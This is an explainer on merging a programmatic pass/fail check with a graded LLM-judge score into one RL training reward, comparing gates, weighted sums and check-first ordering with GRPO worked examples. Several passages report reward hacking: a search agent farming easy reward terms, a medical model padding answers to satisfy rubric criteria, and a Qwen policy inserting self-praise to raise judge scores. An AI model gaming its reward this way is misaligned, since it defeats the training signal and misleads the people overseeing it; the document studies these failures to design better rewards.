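# Combining a Pass/Fail Checker with a Graded Judge in One Training Reward: Gates, Weighted Sums and Check-First Ordering

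## The checker, the judge and the training update that uses them

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes. The model answers the same prompt several times, an outside procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because, for any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, which the update changes.

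For some tasks, a program can easily compute the reward by comparing the last line of a math solution with the known result or by running code against tests. No such program exists for medical advice, so trainers use a second language model as the grader. In many useful tasks, a program can verify one part of the answer, but the rest takes judgment. Each answer then has two scores, but the training update uses only one, so the trainer needs a rule for merging them.

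There are three main rules for combining the checker's result with the judge's grade. A gate counts the grade only if the answer passes the check. A weighted sum adds the two scores, each multiplied by a weight. A check-first ordering ranks every answer that passed above every answer that failed, then sorts each group by grade.

### A task that a program can check only in part

Estimating a causal effect from a dataset is a good example of such a task. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions of this kind, drawn from political science papers and textbooks. One question is how much voting in a November 2007 municipal election changed the probability of voting in the January 2008 primary, among people whose November turnout depended on an experimental mailing. The model gets the question, the data file and a description of the columns. The mailings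 went out at random, so they led some people to vote for reasons unrelated to their interest in politics. A sound analysis uses that randomness in what economists call an instrumental-variable design. The model returns a number and an account of how it got that number.

The number is the part a program can test. A checker is a program that marks an answer pass (1) or fail (0), and for an estimate it can simply be a tolerance around a reference value. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVerify*, a benchmark for model-written causal analyses, pass an estimate when

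|estimate − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.5

Of 426 analyses that ran without an error, 66 (15.5%) failed this test. In 40 of them the number lay outside the tolerance, and in the other 26 the scoring pipeline found no usable number. Tightening the tolerance to 10% raises the failing share to 27.2%, and loosening it to 100% lowers it to 14.1%. Sawarni and colleagues instead test whether the estimate falls inside the reference's 95% confidence interval, which is stricter when the reference estimate is more precise. Both checkers are used for evaluation, but the same few lines of code could supply a training reward.

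An estimate can pass the checker even when the analysis behind it is flawed. When Sawarni and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 on their questions, 83.3% of its estimates fell inside the reference interval, but only 37.9% of its research designs were correct in every field. At least 45% of the answers therefore combined an acceptable number with a flawed design. The share of seriously flawed analyses is smaller, because a single wrong field fails the design test. On 28 of the 44 questions about cutoff-based designs, the model chose the right design but mislabeled the quantity it was estimating. A model may also pass by recalling a published answer. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) includes a test on famous job-training data, where an experiment put the effect on earnings at $1,794, and the researchers had to rule out that the agent was reciting that figure.

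A failed check can also mislead. If the reference is 0.05 and the model reports 5.0 because it worked in percentage points, a plain tolerance check fails it, though Sawarni and colleagues' evaluator can rescale by factors such as 0.01 or 100 to accept such answers. Equally valid choices of estimator can also produce different numbers, and Zhang and colleagues state that their reference is a fixed benchmark path, which they don't claim is the only correct analysis.

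Rule-based checkers in mathematics can reject many correct answers while passing almost no wrong ones. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) collected 750 answers to math problems that are hard to verify automatically. One strict checker passed 10.1% of the correct answers and 0.3% of the wrong ones. A better one passed 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. At a lenient threshold, a reward model, which gives a continuous score, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. These rates will not carry over to data analysis, where guessing within 50% of a number is easier than guessing a formula, but the trade-off between accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones probably will.

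### The judge and its rubric

The judge is a model that gives an answer a graded score, here from 0 to 1, for everything the checker leaves out: the method, the assumptions, the interpretation. It usually works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the score as

j = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

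where each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is that criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also point out that a pass/fail check is a rubric with a single criterion, so the line between the two signals is partly a matter of who does the marking.

In some systems, a judge extracts the value that the checker scores. The grading prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has the judge copy a predicted value from the answer and pass it to a scoring program, without assessing correctness itself. Zhang and colleagues also use a judge to extract the estimate. A human annotator's pass/fail decisions matched the system's in 39 of 44 cases, so even the "hard" check includes some of the judge's error.

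Rubric scores can have different ranges, which matters when a rule adds them to something else. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has the judge grade each criterion from 0 to 4 and divides the grade by 4. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights for bad behavior, so a score is at most 1 but can be negative. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for avoiding the bad behavior, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

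Judges make mistakes too, and cheap ones make many more. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical and science rubrics. In about 4% of its judgments, GPT-5 credited a criterion that the panel rejected. GPT-4o-mini did so in 10.3% of medical judgments and 19.8% of science ones. These rates measure disagreement with the panel, which is a strong reference but can also be wrong.

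For the voting question, suppose a rubric worth 20 points:

- 8 for using the random mailing as the source of variation
- 5 for leaving out variables that voting in November could itself have changed
- 4 for stating the assumptions that the chosen design needs
- 2 for giving a standard error
- 1 for reporting the effect in the right units

Suppose also that the policy produces four answers. Answer A uses the wrong design, comparing November voters with non-voters and ignoring the mailing. It also doesn't discuss assumptions, but its other details are in order and its number happens to fall within the tolerance, so it passes with 8 points, or 0.4. Answer B has the right design and the right number and lacks only the standard error, so it passes with 0.9. Answer C earns every point except the one for units, for 0.95, but its number fails the check. The cause might be a bug in the regression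 code, or just an answer in percentage points where the reference uses proportions, but the check result is 0 either way. Answer D has the wrong design and the wrong number, so it fails the check, and it earns 0.2 for a clear statement of assumptions.

### From scores to an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the training method that most of the work on merged rewards builds on. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

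1. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. The reward function gives each answer one number, r.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each r.
4. The trainer divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This is the answer's advantage: (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. A clip limits how far any one step can move the policy, and an optional penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

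An answer's reward therefore affects the update only through its comparison with the rest of the group. A reward of 0.9 lowers an answer's probability if the other answers average 0.95. Adding 5 to every reward in the group, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. Plesner and colleagues conclude that a judge's accuracy on single criteria is an imperfect guide to its value in training, because the update depends on how the weighted scores separate competing answers.

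Here are the advantages for the four answers when only one signal supplies the reward.

| Answer | Check | Judge's score | Advantage, check alone | Advantage, judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.4 | +1.00 | −0.66 |
| B | pass | 0.9 | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| C | fail | 0.95 | −1.00 | +1.05 |
| D | fail | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.29 |

The check column has rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The judge column has mean 0.6125 and standard deviation 0.32. Both standard deviations use the population formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G. Some work uses the sample formula, which divides by G − 1 and gives smaller advantages. For example, in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with several rewards at once, two answers with different rewards get advantages of ±0.7071, where the population formula gives ±1. Both formulas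 rank the answers in the same order. Other variants don't divide by the standard deviation at all, and this choice matters a good deal when two signals have different scales.

With the check alone, A and B get the same push, although one analysis is sound and the other passed by luck. With the judge alone, C gets the strongest push despite its wrong number, and A loses probability even though it passed the check.

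Tao and colleagues emphasize another weakness of using the check alone. When all the answers in a group pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, the size of the update under pass/fail rewards equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For 16 answers, that is 0.5 when eight pass and about 0.24 when only one does. A graded score can still separate answers that all pass or all fail, which is a large part of the reason for adding one.

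When a program can check everything that matters, the check alone can work very well. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on synthetic causal questions, rewarding only the final answer and the format. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 51.0% after a short warm-up on worked solutions to 93.5% after GRPO. But each of those questions states the causal structure and the probabilities, and has one exact answer to four decimal places. Unlike the voting question, they don't require choosing a research design, so a judge would have had little to add.

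### One notation for the three rules

All three merging rules fit one template. A failed answer with judge's score j earns

f0 + s0·j

and a passed answer earns

f1 + s1·j

Four numbers define a rule. The f terms are floors, which set the reward an answer gets when the judge's score is 0. The s terms are slopes, which set how much the reward rises as the judge's score increases.

| Rule | f0 | s0 | f1 | s1 |
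|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum (weight w on the check, v on the judge) | 0 | v | w | v |
| Check-first ordering | any value | 0 or more | above f0 + s0 | 0 or more |

Under the gate, a failed answer earns 0 whatever its method, and a passed answer earns its judge's score. Under the weighted sum, the two slopes are equal, so a better explanation adds the same reward whether the answer passed or failed, and the gap f1 − f0 is the checker's weight. *DeepAnalyze* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model for data science, was trained with a weighted sum on tasks with reference answers. Half the reward was for a correct result and half was for a score of how well the model had interacted with its tools and data, which is (0, ½, ½, ½) in the notation. Answers in the wrong format got −1, which falls outside the template.

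Check-first ordering gives failed answers rewards from f0 to f0 + s0 and passed answers rewards from f1 to f1 + s1, where f1 must be greater than f0 + s0. Tao and colleagues build their reward from two such ranges, but they first rescale the grader's scores separately for passed and failed answers, so their j measures an answer's standing among answers with the same check result. A weighted sum with w larger than v keeps its two ranges apart, so it is also a check-first ordering.

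GRPO ignores a shift or rescaling of the whole group, so the four numbers matter only relative to each other. The gate (0, 0, 0, 1) and the rule (5, 0, 5, 2) therefore train the policy identically.

Any of the rules, with reasonable weights, puts B at or near the top and D at or near the bottom. The rules differ on A and C, and neither kind of answer is rare. The 45% figure from Sawarni and colleagues suggests that answers like A are common, even if many of them have only a mislabeled quantity. Zhang and colleagues gave models the reference design and its conventions for running the analysis, and 48.5% of the attempts still got the estimate or its standard error wrong, as C does. The open questions are how much reward A should get for a right number reached by a bad method, how much C should get for a good method with a wrong final number, and whether C should ever get more than A.

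## Gating: the judge's score counts only if the check passes

Under a gate, C earns nothing for its good method, and A earns whatever the judge gives it. With c for the check result (1 or 0) and j for the judge's score, the simplest gate is a product:

r = c · j

### The case for putting correctness first

The usual argument for a gate is that, in a sum, a policy can collect reward from the other terms even when its answer is wrong, and some of those terms are much easier to satisfy than getting the answer right. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about small training runs, describes a search agent rewarded with a sum of five terms: overlap between its final answer and the reference, a bonus for drawing the answer from retrieved passages, and penalties for too many tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Between steps 500 and 1000, the training score climbed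 to about 0.50, while exact matches on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to collect reward by searching tidily and citing its passages without getting the answer right.

Verma argues that new weights would only have moved the agent to another mix of easily earned terms, so Verma changed the form of the reward instead. Correctness still added to the reward directly, but the other four terms now went through a gate that closes when the answer is wrong. Verma reports that the gaming stopped. This is one person's experience with one agent, and the gated terms were programmed signals, so it is better evidence for the structure than for gating a judge.

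A judge's rubric has the same weakness when its criteria are summed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on *HealthBench*, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on summed rubric scores raised its score on the usual criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the sum, so a correct decision about urgency can count the same as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce.

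The fix in that paper is to gate the criteria on one another. They are sorted into two to five groups, and a group earns reward only if every criterion in it holds and the answer avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. Satisfying one criterion then raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds too. The model trained this way scored 36.8 on the physician criteria and 35.0 on the usual ones. It beat the model trained on the sum on both, but was still far below the untrained model on the physician criteria. Gating wasn't the only thing that helped. Grouping the original criteria word for word recovered about a third of the loss, and having the judge give one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%.

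The second argument for gating is practical. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) present VARL, a gated method from MIT, and point out that multiplying the two signals removes the need for a coefficient to balance correctness against the other signal. With a weighted sum, someone has to decide how many points of judged quality a pass is worth. A gate also lets the trainer ignore how the judge scores failed answers, because those scores never reach the policy.

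### What the gate does to the four answers

Under c·j the rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.9, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.325 and their standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are about +0.20, +1.55, −0.88 and −0.88.

B rightly gets most of the push. A passes but gets a fifth of the push that the check alone would have given it. If the judge had scored A below 0.3, its reward would have fallen below the group's average, and the update would have made a passing answer less likely. So c·j puts correctness first only in a limited sense. No failed answer can beat a passed one, but a passed answer that the judge scores 0 ties with the failures.

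Whether this is a problem depends on why A scored 0.4. A used the wrong design and got its number by luck, so there's little reason to reinforce it. But a judge can also give 0.4 to a sound analysis that takes an unusual route, and then the gate withholds most of the reward even though the method and the number are both right. The checker can't correct the low score, because the reward for a passing answer is simply the judge's score.

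C and D get the same reward, although the judge scored one at 0.95 and the other at 0.2. People who favor gates want this result because they think a well-written wrong answer should get no reward. It's harder to defend when C's only mistake is giving a percentage where the reference has a proportion. The gate also discards the judge's score whenever the checker wrongly rejects an answer, and if no answer in the group passes, the policy gets no training signal. Verma warns about that last case and suggests warming the policy up first on worked examples or giving partial credit.

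### Paying for the pass itself

The conditional bonus is a gate that fixes A's problem by paying for the pass separately:

r = c · (1 + λj)

A passing answer earns 1, plus up to λ from the judge. In floor-and-slope notation, this is (0, 0, 1, λ). Here are the four answers' advantages as λ changes.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone, c | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| c·(1 + 0.5j) | +0.80 | +1.18 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
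| c·(1 + j) | +0.68 | +1.27 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| c·j | +0.20 | +1.55 | −0.88 | −0.88 |

When λ is 0, the judge's score has no effect. For positive λ, dividing the reward by λ doesn't affect GRPO and gives c·(1/λ + j). So λ only sets the constant, 1/λ, that a passing answer gets on top of the judge's score. As λ grows, this constant approaches zero and the rule approaches the pure product.

The judge's rubric sets the balance between the checker and the judge, even when the formula has no coefficient to tune. If a lenient judge gives every passing answer between 0.8 and 1, a pass adds at least 0.8 to the reward, and the quality of the method can change it by only 0.2. If a strict judge uses the whole range, a passing answer can receive a reward of 0, the same as a failing one.

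When every answer in a group passes, each reward is 1 + λj. GRPO's normalization removes both the 1 and the λ, so the conditional bonus and the pure product give the same advantages. λ affects the advantages only in groups that contain both passes and failures.

Several published rewards have this form, but their bonus is not a rubric score. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives a correct answer a base reward plus a bonus for the quality of its reasoning, and a wrong answer zero or a penalty. The bonus can't be negative, so it never lowers a correct answer's reward below the base. *LexiHorizon* (2026), on long web searches, adds a small bonus for search effort, multiplied by the reward for the answer, so thirty tool calls that end in a wrong answer earn no bonus. A language model grades the answer's correctness on five levels from 0 to 1.

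*ExTra* (2026) instead adds its novelty bonus after GRPO has standardized the check results. If the bonus were the judge's score with a coefficient of 0.5, A's advantage would be 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.20. In the table above, adding the same bonus to the reward itself gave A an advantage of 0.80, because B's larger bonus raised the average that A is compared with. When the whole group passes, *ExTra* pushes every answer up or leaves it alone, while the ordinary conditional bonus pushes the lower-scoring answers down.

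A looser relative multiplies the judge's score by a measurement of whether the judged text helped. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, train a planner that writes reasoning for a second, frozen model, which then writes the code. Their reward is

0.5 · check + 0.5 · (rubric score × uplift)

where uplift is the second model's pass rate with the plan minus its pass rate without it, estimated from three runs of each. A polished plan that changes nothing earns no credit from the judge, and one that hurts loses more the better it reads.

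They also tested the reward without the multiplier, as a plain weighted sum. Averaged over four coding benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model passed 52.28% of problems after training on the check alone, 51.55% with the rubric score added, and 54.89% with the multiplier. So the judge's score helped only when it depended on a measured outcome. The drop from adding the score is under a point, on one model, so I wouldn't draw a conclusion from it. Han and colleagues' rule isn't a strict gate either, since a plan can fail on its scored run and still show positive uplift on the others.

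### Building a gate in code

OpenEnv is a library for building training environments, and OpenEnv's *Rubrics* documents the parts. The naming is a little misleading. Its Gate container wraps a single score. It returns 0 if the score is below a threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged, so a Gate around the checker has no judge in it. To get a product, the trainer needs a second container, Sequential, which runs its components in order, returns 0 as soon as one of them returns 0, and otherwise returns the last component's score only. The source code makes this easy to check:

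- Sequential(Gate(check), judge) gives c·j.
- Sequential(Gate(check), WeightedSum([check, judge], [0.7, 0.3])) gives c·(0.7 + 0.3j), a conditional bonus with λ of about 0.43.

The check appears twice in the second version because Sequential discards every score before the last. For a pass to earn any reward by itself, the last component has to include the check.

Running the check first also lets the trainer skip the judge on failed answers, which can save a lot of money when the judge is a large model and most answers fail. But the trainer then has no record of whether the failures look like C or like D.

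The threshold's exact value doesn't matter for a plain pass/fail checker, since any value above 0 and up to 1 gives the same result. It matters when the check is itself graded, such as the share of unit tests that an answer passes. In the documentation's example, the code must compile and pass at least half the tests. The reward is then a weighted sum, 0.7 times the share of tests passed plus 0.3 times a style score. If a judge's score replaces the style score, an answer that passes six tests out of ten with a perfect judge's score gets 0.72, while one that passes all ten with a judge's score of 0 gets 0.70. OpenEnv's default threshold of 1.0 prevents this by requiring an answer to pass every test.

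### Expected reward as pass rate times quality

Damani and colleagues give a mathematical argument about what a gated policy optimizes. Their graded signal comes from a discriminator instead of a rubric judge. The discriminator is a model trained alongside the policy to tell human-written answers from the policy's own, and its output D is the probability that a human wrote the answer. For a bug fix, the policy must write a patch that passes the unit tests and looks like a programmer wrote it. The reward is c·g(D), where g is some function of that probability. Because failed answers earn 0 regardless of D, the discriminator trains only on answers that pass.

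The expected reward of any gate splits into two factors:

1. Average c·j over everything the policy might write for a prompt.
2. Every failed answer contributes 0, so only the passing answers are left in the sum.
3. Factor out the probability of passing. What remains is the average of j among passing answers.

Expected reward = pass rate × average judge's score among passing answers

In the example group, the pass rate is 0.5 and the two passing answers' scores, 0.4 and 0.9, average 0.65, so the mean reward is 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325. Damani and colleagues instead average the judge's score over all of the policy's answers, which is exact only if passing is uncorrelated with the score. Here that would give 0.5 × 0.6125 = 0.306 instead of 0.325. Their argument still holds if the average covers only the passing answers.

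The policy can therefore gain by raising its pass rate or its score when it passes, and the gain from raising one depends on the current level of the other. They derive two conditions on the graded term from the factorization.

First, the judge's score should be positive. Suppose a judge gives A a score of −0.2. If A passes, the group's average reward is (−0.2 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.175. If A fails, the average rises to 0.225, so the policy gets more reward by getting A's number wrong. Damani and colleagues state this condition for the average score, but a positive average can include negative scores, and a passing answer with a negative score still gets less reward than a failing one. It is safer to require that every passing answer have a positive score.

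Second, the score should be bounded, because an unbounded score makes the updates noisy and lets one answer dominate the rest of its group. The paper compares four choices of g. The numbers below show what a passing answer would earn under each choice if a failed answer earns 0.

| g(D) | D = 0.2 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 | Positive | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(D / (1 − D)) | −1.39 | 0 | 4.60 | no | no |
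| log(1 + D / (1 − D)) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.61 | yes | no |
| √(D / (1 − D)) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 9.95 | yes | no |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.99 | yes | yes |

With the square-root version, a group with two failures, one pass at D = 0.5 and one pass at D = 0.99 gets rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 9.95. The mean is 2.74, so the pass at D = 0.5 is below average and training makes it less likely. With g(D) = D, the same pass gets 0.5 against a mean of 0.37 and becomes more likely. Damani and colleagues use D itself in all their experiments. They also run GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the score directly affects the size of the update, which is another reason to bound the score.

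Their training matched check-only training on accuracy and kept answers closer to the human examples. Some of that may come from the discriminator rather than the gate. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so a trick that becomes common in the policy's answers starts to look machine-written and loses its reward, whereas a fixed rubric judge would keep rewarding it.

The two conditions also apply to a rubric judge, and a score between 0 and 1 nearly meets both without any transformation. The exception is a score of exactly 0, which makes a pass worth no more than a failure. The conditional bonus removes that tie. Rubrics with negative weights, which Plesner and colleagues allow, break the first condition. Before gating such a rubric, a trainer should either rewrite its penalties as credit for avoiding the bad behavior, as Mahmoud and colleagues do, or set negative scores to zero.

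## Weighted sums: check and judge each add to the reward

A gate throws away the judge's score on every failed answer. A weighted sum keeps it:

r = w_c · c + w_j · j

Here w_c is the weight on the check and w_j is the weight on the judge. Only their ratio affects GRPO, so we can scale them to add up to 1.

### What the sum keeps

When every answer in a group fails the check, a gate leaves the policy nothing to learn from. With a weighted sum, the judge's scores still determine the advantages, so an answer with a sound research design gets a higher advantage than one without. For prompts the policy almost never passes, the judge's scores may be the only signal available.

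Grading failed answers helps only if they differ in quality, and in mathematics they seem to. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) grades each step of 1,000 solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter model. It reports that 49.9% of the steps were correct in solutions with a wrong final answer, and 18.2% were wrong in solutions with a right one. Some of the correct steps in failed solutions are probably trivial, so the 49.9% overstates how much a model can learn from a failure. A weighted sum also captures only part of what can be learned, because it gives one reward to the whole text. If Answer C's number is wrong because of a bug, the buggy lines share the credit for the good design.

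Another argument for the sum is that, unlike the product c·j, it lets the trainer read off how many of the judge's points a pass is worth. That number is the ratio w_c / w_j. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7 it is 0.43, or 8.6 of the 20 points in the voting rubric, and someone who knows the subject can object if that seems wrong.

The exchange rate applies to rewards, however, and doesn't determine how much each term influences training. Scale Labs makes this objection to fixed weights inside a rubric, arguing that every answer already meets many of the important criteria, or no answer can meet them yet, so their large weights have no effect. Its method, POW3R, keeps the human weights as the objective but, during training, puts more reward on the criteria that currently separate the policy's answers. The check's weight likewise has no effect when every answer in a group passes or every answer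 fails.

The sum also penalizes a wrongly rejected answer less than a gate does. With weights of 0.3 for the checker and 0.7 for the judge, C loses 0.3 and keeps 0.665 if it fails only because it reports percentage points. Any other wrongly rejected answer would also lose 0.3. This matters most when the checker is strict, like the one that rejected about nine in ten correct answers in Tao and colleagues' test. But C would also keep 0.665 if its number were wrong because of a bug.

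### When a failed answer beats a passed one

An inversion occurs when a failed answer receives more reward than a passed answer to the same prompt. Let j_f be the judge's score for the failed answer and j_p the judge's score for the passed answer.

1. The failed answer earns w_j · j_f.
2. The passed answer earns w_c + w_j · j_p.
3. The failed answer therefore earns more when w_j · (j_f − j_p) > w_c.

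In the voting example, C has 19 rubric points and A has 8. That 11-point lead is more than the 8.6 points a pass is worth, so C gets the higher reward. The rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.58, 0.93, 0.665 and 0.14. Here are the advantages at those weights and at four other settings.

| w_c | w_j | A (pass, 0.4) | B (pass, 0.9) | C (fail, 0.95) | D (fail, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.47 | +1.03 | +0.85 | −1.41 |
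| 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.00 | +1.24 | +0.30 | −1.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.25 | +1.27 | +0.01 | −1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.46 | +1.26 | −0.26 | −1.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.77 | +1.17 | −0.67 | −1.27 |

With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the update makes C more likely and leaves A almost unchanged. The inversion between A and C ends once w_c passes about 0.355. At 0.4 the update still makes C slightly more likely, because D's low reward pulls the group's average below C's reward. C starts losing probability only when w_c is above roughly 0.403, so training can still reinforce wrong answers after the trainer has ruled out inversions.

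Equal weights are enough to prevent every inversion if the judge's scores run from 0 to 1. A failed answer's judge score can exceed a passed answer's by at most 1, so the worst case is a tie between a failed answer with a perfect score and a passed answer with a score of 0. *DeepAnalyze* uses equal weights, so it is at the boundary with check-first ordering. A weighted sum therefore differs from the other rules where the judge outweighs the check.

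Whether that region is desirable depends on what a failed check usually means. If most failures are unit mix-ups and unorthodox but valid estimators, ranking C above A is correct, since A got its number by luck. If most are bugs, the policy learns that a persuasive method section makes up for a wrong result.

### How practitioners set the weights

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team's report on models that simulate software agents' environments, gives the judge more weight than any other published mix. One task is to predict what a terminal will print, given the session so far and a command. A judge scores the prediction from 1 to 5 on each of format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, for a total between 5 and 25. For a subset of the data, a program also tests the prediction. The Qwen team scales that pass/fail result to 0 or 25 to match the judge's range, and weights the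 judge's total and the program's result 9:1.

If the 9:1 ratio sets the weights on each answer's two scores, a pass adds 2.5 points to the reward and each rubric point adds 0.9. A failed prediction then earns more reward than a passed one if its rubric total is at least three points higher, for example from one extra point on three of the five dimensions. The top row of the table applies the same ratio to the voting answers, where training strongly reinforces the failed C and lowers the probability of the passing A.

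The Qwen team wanted the rule mainly as an anchor. During training, the policy had begun to praise itself in its predictions, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because these raised the judge's score. Self-praise doesn't raise the rule's score, but if it gains three rubric points from the judge, it outweighs the rule's verdict. At the same time, the team wrote the judge prompt to require exact matches for predictable content and sent the judge only the extracted prediction, so the rule alone can't be credited with any improvement. The report compares the rubric with two other ways of using a judge but doesn't test the 9:1 ratio.

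Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use equal weights. They train an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, and the reward is

0.5 · answer + 0.5 · rubric score

The answer term is 1 or 0, but here a model decides whether the answer matches the reference. The rubric score follows Gunjal and colleagues' formula. Some criteria describe pitfalls, such as mentioning an object that isn't in the image, and a confirmed pitfall sets both terms to zero. This veto deliberately creates inversions that equal weights alone would prevent. For example, a right answer with a confirmed pitfall gets 0, while a wrong answer that meets half the rubric and avoids the pitfalls gets 0.25.

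On an average of four general and academic benchmarks, the model scored 66.25 after training on the answer alone and 67.74 with the rubric added. A more elaborate version, which standardizes each criterion separately and credits it only to the text up to the relevant sentence, reached 68.04. The plain sum's gain of 1.49 points is modest. The rubric run also used different batch sizes, and Tian and colleagues list a single random seed. The answer-only model scored higher on some tests, including one of visual mathematics (52.16 against 49.37 for the elaborate version).

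A reward can fall halfway between a gate and a sum. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) has a model write its solution as a program made of small functions, and scores it with several automatic tests. The final answer has the largest weight, 1.50. Running without errors (0.50), passing unit tests (0.75) and passing broader property tests (0.50) add up to 1.75, so in a plain sum a wrong answer with flawless functions could beat a right answer with broken ones. To prevent this, a wrong answer keeps only a quarter of its process credit, at most about 0.44 from these three tests. This partial credit still gives the policy something to learn from when every answer in the group is wrong. The design guarantees an ordering of total rewards, but not of individual tokens' advantages after the trainer normalizes them over stretches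 of text.

Direct comparisons of reward designs are small. *Rubric as Reward*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper (not the similarly named work by Gunjal and colleagues), trains a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles under five reward conditions. Its rubric has five criteria. A program can check three of them: the answer, the format, and, using the theorem prover Z3, the validity of each step. The other two, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, need judgment. The model did best when the reward split the machine-checkable signals into separate criteria, answering 51.8% of 166 hard test questions correctly, 6.6 points above the baseline. That gap is about eleven questions, and chance alone could produce it. The model did worse when the reward merged the same signals into a single composite.

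These results don't support adding a judge, because the winning reward consisted of checkable signals. Conditions with nearly the same accuracy differed a good deal on the rubric, and training improved the checkable criteria while the judged ones got worse. *Rubric as Reward* calls this an "optimization tax". *Logic-Verified GRPO*, which uses the same base model and datasets, also found differences that overall accuracy hides. Rewarding only the outcome and rewarding each step that Z3 could verify both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. But on questions whose correct answer is "unknown", the step-rewarded model scored 55.6%, the untrained model 41.7% and the outcome-only model 38.9%. These percentages match 20, 15 and 14 correct answers out of 36, so the differences may come down to a handful of questions.

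A trainer can also change the weights during training. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) tested this on grade-school math with a 4-billion-parameter model. One reward gave credit for an exact answer, plus a small format bonus. The other added up softer signals: closeness to the right number, how predictable the text was to a language model, surface signs of reasoning such as length and step words, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Two hybrids moved gradually from one reward to the other between steps 50 and 150. On 100 test problems, the model trained with the exact reward scored 40%, both hybrids scored 33%, and the model trained with the soft sum scored 28%.

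The results don't support the abstract's claim that the hybrids converge faster and train more stably. Every run reached its peak accuracy by step 4 or 5, before any schedule had started to change, and one hybrid had the least stable rewards of the four. With one seed and 100 problems, the seven-point gap between the exact reward and the hybrids is also within the noise. The soft signals were hand-written formulas, and a competent judge might have done better.

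Stronger claims for mixing tend to rest on using the two rewards for different problems, not adding them for each answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that combining verifiable and rubric rewards beat either alone. In the work it describes, closed-form problems got the check and open-ended questions got the rubric, so no answer needed a weight to balance the two. In contrast, *VeriGate* (2026) reports that training directly on aggregated scores from a model that grades reasoning steps raised those scores while the check results stayed flat.

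### Can fixed weights reach every trade-off?

The standard theoretical objection to weighted sums is that some good compromises can't be reached with any choice of weights. It comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of policies with several goals. Here the two goals are a high pass rate and a high average judge's score. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on both and better on one, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that weighted sums can't always express what a user prefers. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that they can select the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights, which may be only part of the front.

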